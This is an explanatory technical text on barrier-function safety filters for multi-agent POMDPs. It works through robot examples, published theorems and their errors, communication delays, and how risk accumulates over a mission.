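A planner needs grids, samples or finite memory because it has to evaluate many beliefs that the machine may never hold. A check that looks only one step ahead avoids this because it needs only the current belief and the belief that would follow an action, and it can calculate both without rounding. In *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs*, Ahmadi and colleagues built such a check for teams of robots. It uses barrier functions, which control engineers had used to keep walking robots and trucks within safe limits, but applies them to beliefs instead of positions and speeds.

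### One belief for the whole team

In a multi-agent POMDP, each agent has its own actions and observations. A joint action consists of one action per agent, and a joint observation of one observation per agent. The transition and observation probabilities depend on the joint action, and the team shares one reward.

At every step, each agent sends its observation to all the others, so they all have the same joint observation and compute the same joint belief, using the formula for a single machine. Each agent then looks up the joint action in a shared policy and carries out its own part. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, note that such a team is equivalent to a single POMDP with a central controller.

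For a given joint action and joint observation, the belief update is a function, $b_{t+1} = f(b_t)$. Control theorists call this a discrete-time system and have long studied how to keep such systems inside a chosen set. Here the set consists of the joint beliefs with $h(b) \ge 0$.

### The barrier condition

Ahmadi and colleagues limit how far $h$ may fall in one step:

$$h(b_{t+1}) - h(b_t) \ge -\alpha(h(b_t))$$

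Here $\alpha$ is a continuous, increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(r) < r$ for every $r > 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(r) = cr$, with $c$ between 0 and 1.

Safety follows from rearranging the condition to get $h(b_{t+1}) \ge h(b_t) - \alpha(h(b_t))$. If $h(b_t)$ is positive, the right-hand side is positive because $\alpha(h(b_t)) < h(b_t)$. If $h(b_t)$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero because $\alpha(0) = 0$. So a belief that starts in the safe set stays there, as long as the team finds an action that meets the condition at every step.

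With $\alpha(r) = cr$, repeating the inequality gives $h(b_t) \ge (1-c)^t\, h(b_0)$. If the team starts outside the safe set, $h(b_0)$ is negative and the bound rises towards zero, so the belief approaches the set but may never enter it. Liu (2020) points out in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* that $\alpha$ must then also be defined for negative numbers, which the usual definition leaves out.

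The rover from the earlier examples shows how $\alpha$ controls the share of the remaining margin that the rover may use in a single step. Let $h(b) = 0.05 - b(\text{unsafe})$. The condition applies to the predicted belief, since the rover hasn't made its next observation yet. One advance lowers $h$ from 0.05 to 0.01, a fall of 0.04. With $\alpha(r) = 0.5r$ the largest permitted fall is 0.025, so "advance" fails the check. With $\alpha(r) = 0.9r$ it is 0.045, so "advance" passes. The predicted risk is 4% in both cases, within the 5% limit.

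On smoother ground, each advance is unsafe with probability 0.01. With the alarm unplugged, a plain 5% limit allows five advances. The rover has to stop after four with $\alpha(r) = 0.5r$ and after two with $\alpha(r) = 0.3r$. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves more margin in case the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, but the rover doesn't get as far.

### Safe actions that fail the check

Ahmadi and colleagues state a stronger theorem than the proof above supports. They claim that a set is invariant if and only if a barrier function exists for it, but the "only if" half is false.

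Suppose a drone can pick up the rover and set it down at a random spot, and 5% of the spots are unsafe. The rover's predicted probability of being unsafe is then 0.05, whatever it was before. This satisfies the limit, so the safe belief set is invariant under the action. But $h$ drops to zero from any starting value, and the barrier condition requires a positive $h$ to stay positive. Choosing a different $h$ for the same set doesn't help, because any such function is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. The barrier condition fails in the same way for any system whose dynamics send every point to the boundary.

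The error is in the second half of the published proof. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that $h$ can never fall if the set is invariant, but they consider only points on the edge of the set. They then construct $\alpha(r)$ from the largest difference between two values of $h$ that both lie between 0 and $r$. If $h$ takes all those values, the largest difference is $r$, so $\alpha(r) = r$, which their definition excludes.

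If the definition allowed $\alpha(r) = r$, the condition would reduce to $h(b_{t+1}) \ge 0$, which is just invariance, and the equivalence would be true but trivial. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a definition that allows this. Liu remarks that the plain condition appears weaker than the one in the 2019 paper, but does not describe the theorem as wrong.

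Liu also proves a converse that does hold under mild technical conditions. If a system stays safe despite every disturbance up to some size, then a barrier function exists that covers any smaller disturbance. The theorem doesn't cover the rover and the drone because the slightest disturbance could push the belief over the limit. Liu's barrier function also corresponds to a set built from the states the system can reach, which may be smaller than the designer's intended safe set. A similar gap exists in continuous time. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) describes the usual barrier condition as sufficient but not necessary, and closes the gap with a factor that varies with the state.

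No published correction to the paper by Ahmadi and colleagues has turned up. The Caltech library's record of the paper, last updated in 2021, lists none, and the same four researchers repeated the theorem in 2020. However, in a later barrier theorem from *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2020), Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames claim only that a barrier function implies safety.

The safety guarantee requires only that the condition be sufficient for safety. The condition isn't necessary, so the filter can reject harmless actions and keep the team from taking good ones. Ahmadi and colleagues justify their filter by wrongly saying that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, which would mean that every rejected action is unsafe.

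### Combining several requirements

A mission usually has more than one safety requirement, each with its own function $h_i$. If all of them must hold, the designer uses the smallest value, $\min_i h_i(b)$, which is non-negative only if every $h_i$ is. If one is enough, the designer uses the largest, $\max_i h_i(b)$. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the barrier condition on the minimum or maximum keeps the combined requirement true. Such combinations need special mathematics in continuous time, because a minimum of smooth functions can have kinks where it has no derivative. The discrete-time condition uses only differences between successive values, so it doesn't need a derivative.

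A single check on the minimum is more lenient than separate checks. Suppose two requirements have values of 0.01 and 0.05, and $\alpha(r) = 0.5r$. The minimum must stay at or above 0.005, so the larger value may fall from 0.05 to 0.005 in one step. A separate check would stop it from falling below 0.025. Both versions keep the team safe. With the maximum, the requirement that holds can change from step to step, so a rover that must be either in radio contact or on known ground may switch between the two as long as one always holds.

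### Choosing and correcting actions

If the team has no plan, Ahmadi and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that computes the belief resulting from each joint action and discards the actions that fail the condition. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest expected immediate reward. A variant checks a separate requirement for each agent, using only the part of the joint belief that concerns that agent.

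If the team has a plan, a safety filter checks the planned joint action. If the action passes, the team carries it out. Otherwise the filter goes through all the joint actions as before and picks the safe one whose immediate reward is closest to that of the planned action.

Choosing the safe action whose reward is closest to the planned action's is meant to change the plan as little as possible, but the difference in reward is a crude measure of that change. If the planned action has a reward of 5 and the safe alternatives have rewards of 4 and 9, the filter picks the action with a reward of 4. Two actions with equal rewards may also send the robots in opposite directions. Neither algorithm looks beyond the next step, so an action that passes may lead the team to a place from which the goal is hard to reach.

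In the main simulation, a drone, a Segway and a small tracked vehicle called a Flipper must together retrieve a sample from unknown terrain. The drone is good at finding the sample and the Flipper at assessing the ground. The Segway collects the sample but cannot sense its surroundings. Each robot can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells, so there are $5^3 = 125$ joint actions. A move usually ends in the intended cell but sometimes in one of the eight cells around it.

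For every cell, the team tracks the probability that the Segway can drive there and the probability that it contains the sample. Both start at 0.5. The mission fails if the Segway enters a cell where it can't drive, and each action must have at least a 95% probability of avoiding this. The Segway therefore can't enter an uninspected cell, and progress depends on what the drone and the Flipper report.

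Ahmadi and colleagues gave the filter a nearly optimal plan that violated the 95% requirement. The filter rejected a move towards bad terrain, and the Segway took a longer route along a wall to the sample. The Segway also reached the sample without the filter, because control in the simulation was perfect. The experiment demonstrates that the Segway can still complete the mission when the filter changes its route. It doesn't measure how many failures the filter prevents, because the paper shows one trajectory for each case and reports no failure rates.

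The 95% requirement applies to each action separately, so it doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission to 5%.

### Requirements that involve time

A safety requirement must hold at every step, but missions also have goals that the team must eventually reach and rules that apply only until something happens. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to such requirements by writing them in distribution temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Statements in this logic can concern either the hidden state or the belief. A statement about the belief has the form $f(b) < 0$, where the designer chooses $f$.

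The paper translates each kind of statement into a test on the belief:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The hidden state is in a set $A$ | $h(b) = \sum_{s \in A} b(s) - 1$ |
| The hidden state is not in $A$ | $h(b) = \sum_{s \notin A} b(s) - 1$ |
| $f(b) < 0$ | $h(b) = -f(b) + \delta$, with a small positive $\delta$ |
| $f(b) \ge 0$ | $h(b) = f(b)$ |
| Both of two requirements | the minimum of their functions |
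| At least one of two requirements | the maximum of their functions |
| A requirement at the next step | its function at the next belief |
| One requirement until another holds | the first function, as long as the second is negative |
| A requirement eventually | a finite-time barrier function |
| A requirement always | its function at every step |

The tests for the hidden state pass only if the belief gives the permitted states a total probability of exactly 1, because any probability elsewhere means the machine may be outside them. The function $h$ is therefore never positive, and it is zero only when the team is certain that the machine is in a permitted state. This leaves no margin whose use $\alpha$ could limit, and the requirement becomes almost-sure safety, which the rover can meet only by never advancing. A designer who accepts a 5% risk must instead constrain the belief itself,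 for example with $0.05 - b(\text{unsafe}) \ge 0$.

Two other rows need care. In the test for $f(b) < 0$, the sign of $\delta$ appears to be wrong, since $-f(b) + \delta \ge 0$ also accepts values of $f$ between 0 and $\delta$. Subtracting $\delta$ would give the intended result. The "until" test is weaker than the paper's definition, which requires the second condition to come true eventually. The test only requires the first condition to hold until then, so a team could pass it forever without the second condition ever coming true. Adding a finite-time barrier function for the second condition would fix this.

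A finite-time barrier function $\tilde h$ is negative outside the goal set and has to rise at a minimum rate. With constants $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon > 0$, the condition is

$$\tilde h(b_{t+1}) - \rho\, \tilde h(b_t) \ge \varepsilon(1-\rho)$$

Rearranged, it says that $\varepsilon - \tilde h(b_{t+1}) \le \rho\,(\varepsilon - \tilde h(b_t))$. The distance between $\tilde h$ and the positive target $\varepsilon$ shrinks by at least the factor $\rho$ at every step. Since $\tilde h$ approaches a positive number, it must cross zero after a limited time:

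$$t^* \le \frac{\log\big((\varepsilon - \tilde h(b_0))/\varepsilon\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

The paper's simulation uses $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If $\tilde h$ starts at $-0.5$, the bound on the number of steps is $\log 6 / \log(1/0.99) \approx 178.3$, so the team reaches the goal set within 179 steps. In the first step, $\tilde h$ has to rise by at least 0.006.

Even such a small rise can be impossible. The simulation's goal is a probability above 0.5 that the Segway is in the same cell as the sample. If the Segway is certainly several cells away, no single move makes this probability positive. A function that also increases as the Segway gets closer would be easier to satisfy than one based on arrival alone.

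The simulation uses the same three robots. The Segway must always avoid the Flipper and three obstacles with a probability of at least 0.9 and eventually reach the sample. The drone and the Flipper plan their own exploration, while the Segway repeats one action and relies on the filter for everything else. Without the filter, $h$ becomes negative many times, but with it $h$ stays positive and $\tilde h$ is positive at the end. This result again comes from a single scenario, and a robot that only repeats one action is a weak baseline.

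### Joint states and multiplied probabilities

The method avoids a grid over beliefs, but it still needs the joint belief, which assigns a probability to every joint state. On a map of 10 by 10 cells, three robots have a million possible combinations of positions. If each cell also has two unknown yes-or-no properties, the map can be in $2^{200}$ different conditions, and the total comes to about $10^{66}$ joint states, too many for any computer to store a probability for each. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, and the greedy algorithm checks all of them at every step.

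In practice, teams store separate probabilities for each robot and each cell, called marginals. The 2019 simulation keeps maps with one probability per cell, and Ahmadi and colleagues note that safety depends on only part of the belief, so the team needn't compute the rest. Marginals are enough for a requirement about one robot and one known hazard, but they may not be enough for a requirement about collisions, because a collision involves two uncertain positions.

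The 2020 specification calculates the probability that the Segway and the Flipper are in the same place by multiplying the probabilities of their positions, and it requires the product to be at most 0.1. Multiplying them is correct only if the two positions are independent given everything the team has observed.

Suppose the two robots stand on a slope above a hollow. With probability 0.2 the ground is loose and both slide into the hollow, and otherwise both stay where they are. Each robot is in the hollow with probability 0.2, so the product is 0.04, which satisfies the specification's limit of 0.1. However, the true probability that both are in the hollow is 0.2, which exceeds the limit.

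Multiplying the robots' separate probabilities can also overestimate the risk of collision. Suppose two robots take turns in a doorway, and each is in it with probability 0.4. The product is 0.16, which exceeds the limit, although a collision is impossible.

If the marginals are $p$ and $q$, the true probability of both events lies between $\max(0, p+q-1)$ and $\min(p, q)$. A designer who has only the marginals can therefore use $\min(p, q)$ as a safe bound in place of the product. This gives 0.2 on the slope and correctly rejects it. At the doorway it gives 0.4, which is even more overcautious than the product.

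Observations can create such dependence even if the robots start out independent. A sensor that measures the distance between two robots links their positions, because an error about one then implies an error about the other. In some problems, though, multiplying is exact. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) simulates two robots that search a disaster area for victims. The area's cells start out independent, and they stay independent because the robots know their own positions exactly and each observation concerns only the cell in which the robot stands.

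### Late and missing messages

A joint belief also requires every observation to reach every agent without noise or delay. This assumption makes planning much easier. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) notes that a team with free and perfect communication is a multi-agent POMDP. Without this assumption, planning for a limited number of steps is in general NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time.

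Suppose another robot plans for the rover and receives its alarm signals by radio. The rover has advanced once and its alarm has stayed silent. If the planner knows this, it can approve a second advance, as before. If the message takes one step to arrive, the planner has no more information than it would if the rover had no alarm. It predicts a risk of 0.078, so the rover must wait. A planner that ignored the delay and treated the rover's starting belief as current would calculate a risk of 0.04 and approve the second advance, although the true risk is 0.078.

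*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes the general case of a fixed delay of $k$ steps. All agents know the complete joint history up to $k$ steps ago, so they can compute the joint belief for that moment and plan separately from there. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026), the delay is random and can differ between pairs of agents, so each agent may be missing different messages.

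If the connection fails completely, the agents cannot carry out a joint policy as designed. *Planning Not to Talk* (2022) designs joint policies that still perform well when each agent has to carry out its part alone. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020) studies teams of repair robots. When a robot can't reach a shared server, it falls back on its own local belief and assumes that the others are following a simple policy agreed in advance.

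A barrier check can be ineffective when robots hold different beliefs, even if each robot applies it correctly. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a narrow passage. "You go, I wait" and "I go, you wait" are both safe joint actions. If their beliefs differ, each robot may prefer the plan in which it goes first. Each checks its preferred joint action, finds it safe and enters the passage, so they meet in the middle. Neither robot checked the joint action that the team performed. Kundu and colleagues describe a collision of this kind. Indelman (2025), in *Robot Safety in Partially Observable Domains*, argues that keeping all beliefs identical would require "prohibitively frequent" data sharing.

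Kundu and colleagues let two robots confirm, without sharing all their data, that they will choose the same joint action. A robot first finds the best joint action for its own belief. It then works out what its partner would choose for every observation the partner may have made. Since the partner doesn't know the robot's observations either, the robot also considers every observation the partner might attribute to it. If all the calculations lead to the same joint action, the robots act without communicating. Otherwise, they exchange data and repeat the procedure, which always ends after finitely many rounds.

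The guarantee assumes that both robots know each other's past actions and sensor models, and that any messages they send are perfect. The new procedure also takes a lot of computing. In the search simulation with the least informative starting belief, planning took 1.2 seconds with constant communication and 17.8 seconds with the new procedure. A relaxed version, which reduces the number of messages by accepting agreement on only some of the possible observations, took up to 409 seconds.

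Choosing the same joint action prevents the accident in the passage but doesn't make the action safe. A robot's local belief is an average of the joint beliefs that the missing observations could produce. If the rover's alarm sounds but a teammate never receives the signal, the teammate still calculates $h = 0.01$, even though the joint belief is far outside the safe set. To keep the joint belief in the safe set, the teammate would have to apply the barrier condition to every observation it might have missed, including the alarm.

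Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, do reason over the missing observations, but to improve performance, not safety. Each robot calculates how likely a joint action is to be the best one given all the team's data, and communicates if no action is likely enough to be the best. In a small fire-detection task, two robots had to reduce their uncertainty about where the fires were. The method scored −1.31 over 25 runs when judged on all the data, the same as a team that shared everything, while planners that used only local data scored −1.37.

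Their probabilistic guarantee has the same problem of multiplied marginals. They multiply the probability that an action is the best one by the probability that the partner chooses it, and use the product as the probability of both. Both events depend on the same unseen observation, so they are generally not independent. If each has a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.49, but the true probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The guarantee is correct when both probabilities are 1.

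## Future observations, available actions and accumulated risk

A barrier check accepts or rejects an action by comparing the present belief with the next one. The next belief also depends on an observation the machine hasn't made yet, so the designer has to decide which possible next beliefs to test. Even a well-chosen test protects a mission only if at least one action passes it at each belief the machine reaches, and the small risks it allows don't add up to a large one.

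### The observation comes after the action

The barrier theorem of Ahmadi and colleagues applies only when both the action and the observation are fixed. Their greedy algorithm takes the current observation as an input and uses it for every candidate action.

Suppose the rover is certain that it is safe, and its last reading was silence. The algorithm computes the belief after "advance" as if the next reading will also be silence, gets a 0.0046 probability of danger and approves the action. If the last reading was a false alarm, the algorithm gets 0.273 and rejects the same action from the same belief. The actual probability of danger from advancing is 4% in both cases. The calculation would be correct if it used the reading that follows the action, but then the algorithm could run only after the rover had acted, too late to reject the action.

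A check made in advance has to allow for every observation that may follow. The resulting posteriors can differ widely, but they average to the predicted belief $b^-$, as in the example of 1,000 rovers. To prove this in general, let $P(o) = \sum_x O(o \mid x, a)\, b^-(x)$ be the probability of observing $o$, and let $b'_o$ be the posterior after it. The update formula divides by $P(o)$, so weighting each posterior by $P(o)$ cancels the division:

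$$\sum_o P(o)\, b'_o(s) = \sum_o O(o \mid s, a)\, b^-(s) = b^-(s)$$

The last step holds because, in any state $s$, the probabilities of all the observations sum to one. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023) use the Gaussian version of this fact in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*. They treat the unknown measurement as random and find that its correction to the estimated position is zero on average.

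On average, an observation doesn't lower a machine's estimated probability of being unsafe. If the predicted belief puts that probability exactly at the limit and the observation carries any information about the danger, at least one possible reading raises it above the limit.

### Predicted beliefs, every posterior, or most posteriors

A designer can apply a limit on the probability of being unsafe in the following ways:

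| The limit applies to | Rover, one advance, 5% limit | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted belief | Passes, at 0.04 | After the action, the machine is unsafe with probability at most 5%, averaged over the observations |
| Every posterior | Fails, since an alarm gives 0.273 | The belief stays in the safe set whatever the machine observes |
| The posterior, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ | Passes if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.132 | The belief stays in the safe set in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases, with no limit on the rest |

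The limit on every posterior is much stricter than it looks. An alarm multiplies the odds of being unsafe by nine, so the posterior after an alarm stays within 5% only if the rover's predicted probability is at most 0.0058. Better sensors make the limit harder to meet. If a perfect sensor replaces the alarm, the posterior after one advance is 1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, so the advance violates the limit, as would any advance with nonzero risk. Many ordinary sensors have the same effect. For example, a distance reading with Gaussian noise can, in rare cases, be extreme enough to push the posterior arbitrarily close to 1.

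The perfect sensor doesn't change the predicted belief, but it makes the limit on most posteriors easier to meet, because $\varepsilon$ needs to be only 0.04 instead of 0.132. However, this kind of limit constrains the machine's actual state less. If 90% of posteriors give at most a 5% probability of being unsafe and the rest can give any probability, the overall probability of being unsafe can be as high as 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145.

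A limit on the predicted belief also constrains the posteriors. If the predicted probability of being unsafe is $p$, the posterior is at least $\lambda$ with probability at most $p/\lambda$, since otherwise the average posterior would exceed $p$. For the rover, a posterior of 0.5 or more has probability at most 0.08. The bound is weak near the limit. It allows a posterior of 0.05 or more with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.132.

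A planner that samples observations can check only the posteriors in its sample. In its strictest setting, the algorithm of Zhitnikov and Indelman rejects an action as soon as one sampled posterior breaks the limit. If it draws ten observations for the rover's advance, there is a 0.24 probability that all ten are silent, in which case it would accept an action it should reject.

### Running out of safe actions

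Suppose the rover's alarm is unplugged and driving onto a loose slope carries a 3% risk. This is below the 5% limit, so the rover drives on. Every action available on the slope, including standing still, takes it from safe to unsafe with probability 0.04. The predicted probability of being unsafe is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04 ≈ 0.069 for each action. This exceeds the limit, so the greedy algorithm has no action to choose.

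The belief 0.03 is in the safe belief set, but no action from there keeps the rover inside the set, so the set is not controlled-invariant. In principle the designer can find its largest controlled-invariant part by removing every belief from which no action leads back into the set. Some of the remaining beliefs may have depended on the ones just removed, so the designer repeats this until nothing changes. On the slope, the first round leaves only probabilities up to 0.0104. The second leaves nothing, because even a rover that is certain of its safety moves to 0.04, which is above 0.0104. The rover can therefore stay on the slope within the limit for at most one step, whatever its initial belief.

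This elimination quickly becomes unmanageable when there are observations. If the limit is a linear inequality, the beliefs that survive each round form a collection of flat-sided regions. For each action, the designer must consider every combination of one region per observation, so the number of regions can grow as fast as the number of Sondik's vectors in exact planning. Many regions may overlap or be empty, but the procedure may still need infinitely many rounds. Vahs and colleagues (2026) describe the construction of suitable certificates for general nonlinear, stochastic systems as a largely open problem, and belief spaces add many dimensions to that problem.

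Requiring every posterior to stay in the set can rule out standing still. Suppose the rover has parked on firm ground, where waiting adds no risk, but its alarm still gives a reading at every step. One alarm raises a belief of 0.03 to 0.218. If the starting probability is smaller, false alarms can still break the limit, but it takes more of them in a row. The elimination therefore removes every belief except certainty, so over a long run this requirement is as strict as almost-sure safety.

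It helps if the machine can move away from danger. If backing away from a cliff always brings the predicted probability down to 0.0058 or less, every posterior is within 5% again and the set is controlled-invariant. Without such an action, a designer may have to assume that the problem doesn't occur. Vahs and colleagues assume that a measurement never takes a safe belief out of the safe set. By the averaging property, this can't hold at the limit if the measurement is informative about the danger. Their proof also assumes that the filter's optimisation always has a solution.

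A backup policy avoids the search for the largest set. The designer chooses one simple behaviour, such as parking or returning to base, and the filter accepts an action only if the backup would still be safe afterwards. The beliefs from which the backup stays within the limit form a controlled-invariant set by construction, although perhaps a small one. These beliefs are easier to check because the backup fixes the action at each one. The rover would have computed a risk of 0.069 for driving onto the slope and leaving again, and would have stayed off.

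### Planning again after a surprise

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the state and plans again. As a backup, each plan must end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe. The scheme is recursively feasible if a valid plan at one step guarantees a valid plan at the next. The usual proof constructs the next plan by removing the first action from the old one and adding a final action that keeps the system in the terminal set. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) repeats this proof for its own method. The paper allows for noise by shrinking the safe set by a margin, and warns that an overcautious margin can leave the set empty, in which case there is no valid plan to begin with.

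Unbounded noise is harder to handle because it can push the system far from the old plan. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, describe two common remedies. Some controllers switch to a backup when no valid plan exists. Others plan from a fictitious state, such as the one the old plan predicted, and so keep a guarantee that was correct at the start but ignores the latest measurement. Fiacchini and colleagues compare this to a driver who has calculated that a puncture is unlikely and then has one: "The flat tire must be fixed." Similarly, the rover's 4% risk was correct before the advance but no longer applies after an alarm.

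Proofs for controllers that work from estimates show the same trade-off. *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a Gaussian belief, but starts each plan from the previously predicted state. This is enough to prove recursive feasibility and satisfaction of the chance constraint at every time step. *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* (2025) proves both properties for a surgical robot with biased noise in its state estimates, provided that a valid plan exists at the start. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves recursive feasibility if there is a valid plan for the mean of the starting distribution. By contrast, *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) starts from the new Kalman estimate and guarantees a valid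 next plan only with a certain probability. If this probability were 99% at every step and the steps were independent, a 100-step run would finish without interruption only 37% of the time.

Fiacchini and colleagues plan from the measured state and enlarge the constraints by the smallest factor that makes a plan possible, so a valid plan always exists. For example, a rover that must stay within 10 metres of a track might temporarily be allowed 12. They prove that for linear systems the need for enlargement vanishes over time on average. While the rover's limit is enlarged, the guarantee covers only the 12-metre limit.

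A controller can also use the latest information and keep the original limit on overall risk. It requires each new plan to be no riskier than the rest of the old plan, with both risks calculated from the latest information. The rest of the old plan passes this test, so there is always a valid plan. The old plan's updated risks, weighted by the probability of each observation, average to its original risk, so the original limit still holds over all runs. If the rover's plan is to advance once and stop, its risk is 0.273 after an alarm and 0.0046 after silence, which averages to 0.04. If no new plan exceeds the risk for its observation, the overall risk stays within the 5% limit.

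Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, similarly update the probabilities at every step. For linear systems with Gaussian disturbances, they prove that their controller is recursively feasible and satisfies the original chance constraints. The controller also re-optimises how it will react to disturbances, whereas earlier methods with both guarantees fixed those reactions in advance. The proof assumes that the controller measures the state directly, so it doesn't cover a machine that has only a belief about the state. For limits on risk over a whole mission, *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) shows that recursive feasibility holds in expected value, but a single disturbance can still make the remaining mission riskier than planned.

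Planning for future observations takes a lot of computation. *State estimation for control* (2023) notes that optimal control from partial observations is intractable in all but the simplest cases, and that stochastic MPC typically plans without relying on future measurements. Such a plan cannot include a rule such as "stop if the alarm sounds". Over ten advances, the rover's risk is 0.335 if it ignores the alarm and 0.226 if it stops at the first one, so a planner that leaves out future alarms overestimates the risk by almost half.

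### Small risks over a whole mission

A machine that faces a 5% risk at every step, given that it has been safe so far, survives 20 steps with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.358$. To survive them with probability 0.95, it needs a risk per step of

$$1 - 0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.00256$$

This is about a twentieth of the limit that the designer might have written down at first.

A filter that updates the belief doesn't prevent this accumulation. Suppose the rover applies a 5% limit to the predicted probability of being unsafe before each advance, and stops for good at the first alarm. This probability is 0.04 for the first advance. If no alarm sounds, it rises to 0.044 for the second and levels off at 0.045, so every advance meets the limit. Every advance also satisfies the barrier condition with $\alpha(r) = 0.9r$. Yet this is the controller with the memory states "go" and "stopped", whose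 total risk is 0.294. Each time no alarm sounds, the updated probability falls to about 0.005, so the next advance can add another 4% and stay under the limit, but the rovers that became unsafe without an alarm are still unsafe.

A risk budget limits the sum of the risks over all steps instead. Say the designer allows a total of 5%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the mission risk stays within the budget even if the events depend on each other. An equal split over 20 steps gives 0.25% each. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) formulates driving as a POMDP with a limit on the total collision probability over the planning horizon, which allows the planner to divide the risk unevenly. Suppose a rover has to cross one stretch with a risk of 4% and 19 stretches with a risk of 0.05% each. The sum is 4.95%, which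 is within the budget, but an equal split would forbid the 4% stretch.

Vahs and colleagues divide the mission into $M$ intervals separated by measurements. If the risk in each interval is at most $\bar\delta$, their lower bound on the probability of staying safe throughout is $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. To keep the mission risk to $\delta$, this bound requires $\bar\delta = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/M}$, but they misprint the formula as $\bar\delta = 1 - \delta^{1/M}$. For a 5% mission risk and 20 intervals, the printed formula allows a risk of 13.9% per interval, and the bound then guarantees a probability of staying safe of only 0.05 instead of 0.95.

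Multiplying is also valid only if the limit for each interval holds given that the machine has been safe so far. A limit given only the observations doesn't ensure this, because a failure in one interval may rule out failure in another. The sum rule still applies and is only slightly looser: 20 intervals at 0.00256 give a bound of 0.0512, compared with 0.05 from multiplying.

Limiting the risk at each step to a fixed positive value, however small, does not limit the total risk of a mission with no end. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a system with unbounded disturbances will almost surely leave any bounded safe set eventually, because a large enough disturbance will arrive. A safety guarantee for such a system must therefore state the period it covers.

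### Turning mission risk into a belief

The belief includes accumulated risk if the designer makes unsafe states absorbing, so that the system can never leave them. A limit on the probability of being unsafe at the last step, as predicted at the start, then limits the risk over the whole mission. For the rover variant that recovers after each step, this change raises the predicted probability of being unsafe at step ten from 0.04 to 0.335, which is the true mission risk.

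A real machine may enter an unsafe state without detecting it and keep running. In that case the designer should keep the original state and add a yes-or-no flag that records whether the system has ever been unsafe. This at most doubles the number of hidden states and leaves the sensor model unchanged. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses such a flag so that dynamic programming can handle limits on risk over the whole run, and *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) also enlarges the state for this purpose. A machine that observes its state can determine the flag's value, but in a POMDP the flag is hidden and becomes part of the belief.

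If unsafe states are absorbing, limiting the mission risk also limits how often the belief assigns them a high probability. Suppose the mission risk is $\Delta$. Among runs in which the believed probability of being unsafe ever reaches $\lambda$ or more, at least a fraction $\lambda$ are unsafe when it first does so, and they remain unsafe. The probability of reaching this threshold during a mission is therefore at most $\Delta/\lambda$. With a mission risk of 5%, the believed probability reaches 50% in at most 10% of missions. To guarantee from this bound that it stays below 5% in at least 95% of missions, a designer needs a mission risk of at most 0.25%.

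Stochastic barrier functions give a similar bound without a special model of failure. Cosner and colleagues require that $h$ keep at least a share $q$ of its value on average, with $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge q\, h(x_k)$$

If $h$ is never greater than $M$, they prove that

$$P(\text{the system leaves the safe set within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\, q^K$$

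The proof uses $M - h$ to construct a non-negative quantity that doesn't increase on average. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity reaches $c$ times its starting value with probability at most $1/c$. If $q = 0.99$ and $h$ starts at its maximum, the bound is 18% after 20 steps and 63% after 100. Lowering the 20-step bound to 5% requires $q \approx 0.9974$.

Many controllers test $h$ at the average next state, where it can be higher than the average of $h$. Suppose a walking robot must stay on a path one metre wide, with $h = 0.25 - y^2$, where $y$ is its distance from the middle in metres. If $y$ at the next step has a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then $h$ at the mean is 0.0099, but the mean of $h$ is −0.0001. Cosner and colleagues add a correction for this difference. In their simulations of a four-legged robot on a path of this width, with 50 runs for each controller,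 the corrected controller left the path least often and by the smallest distances. In another simulation, their theoretical bound was far above the measured failure rate. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) derives another bound, also not necessarily tight, from Freedman's inequality.

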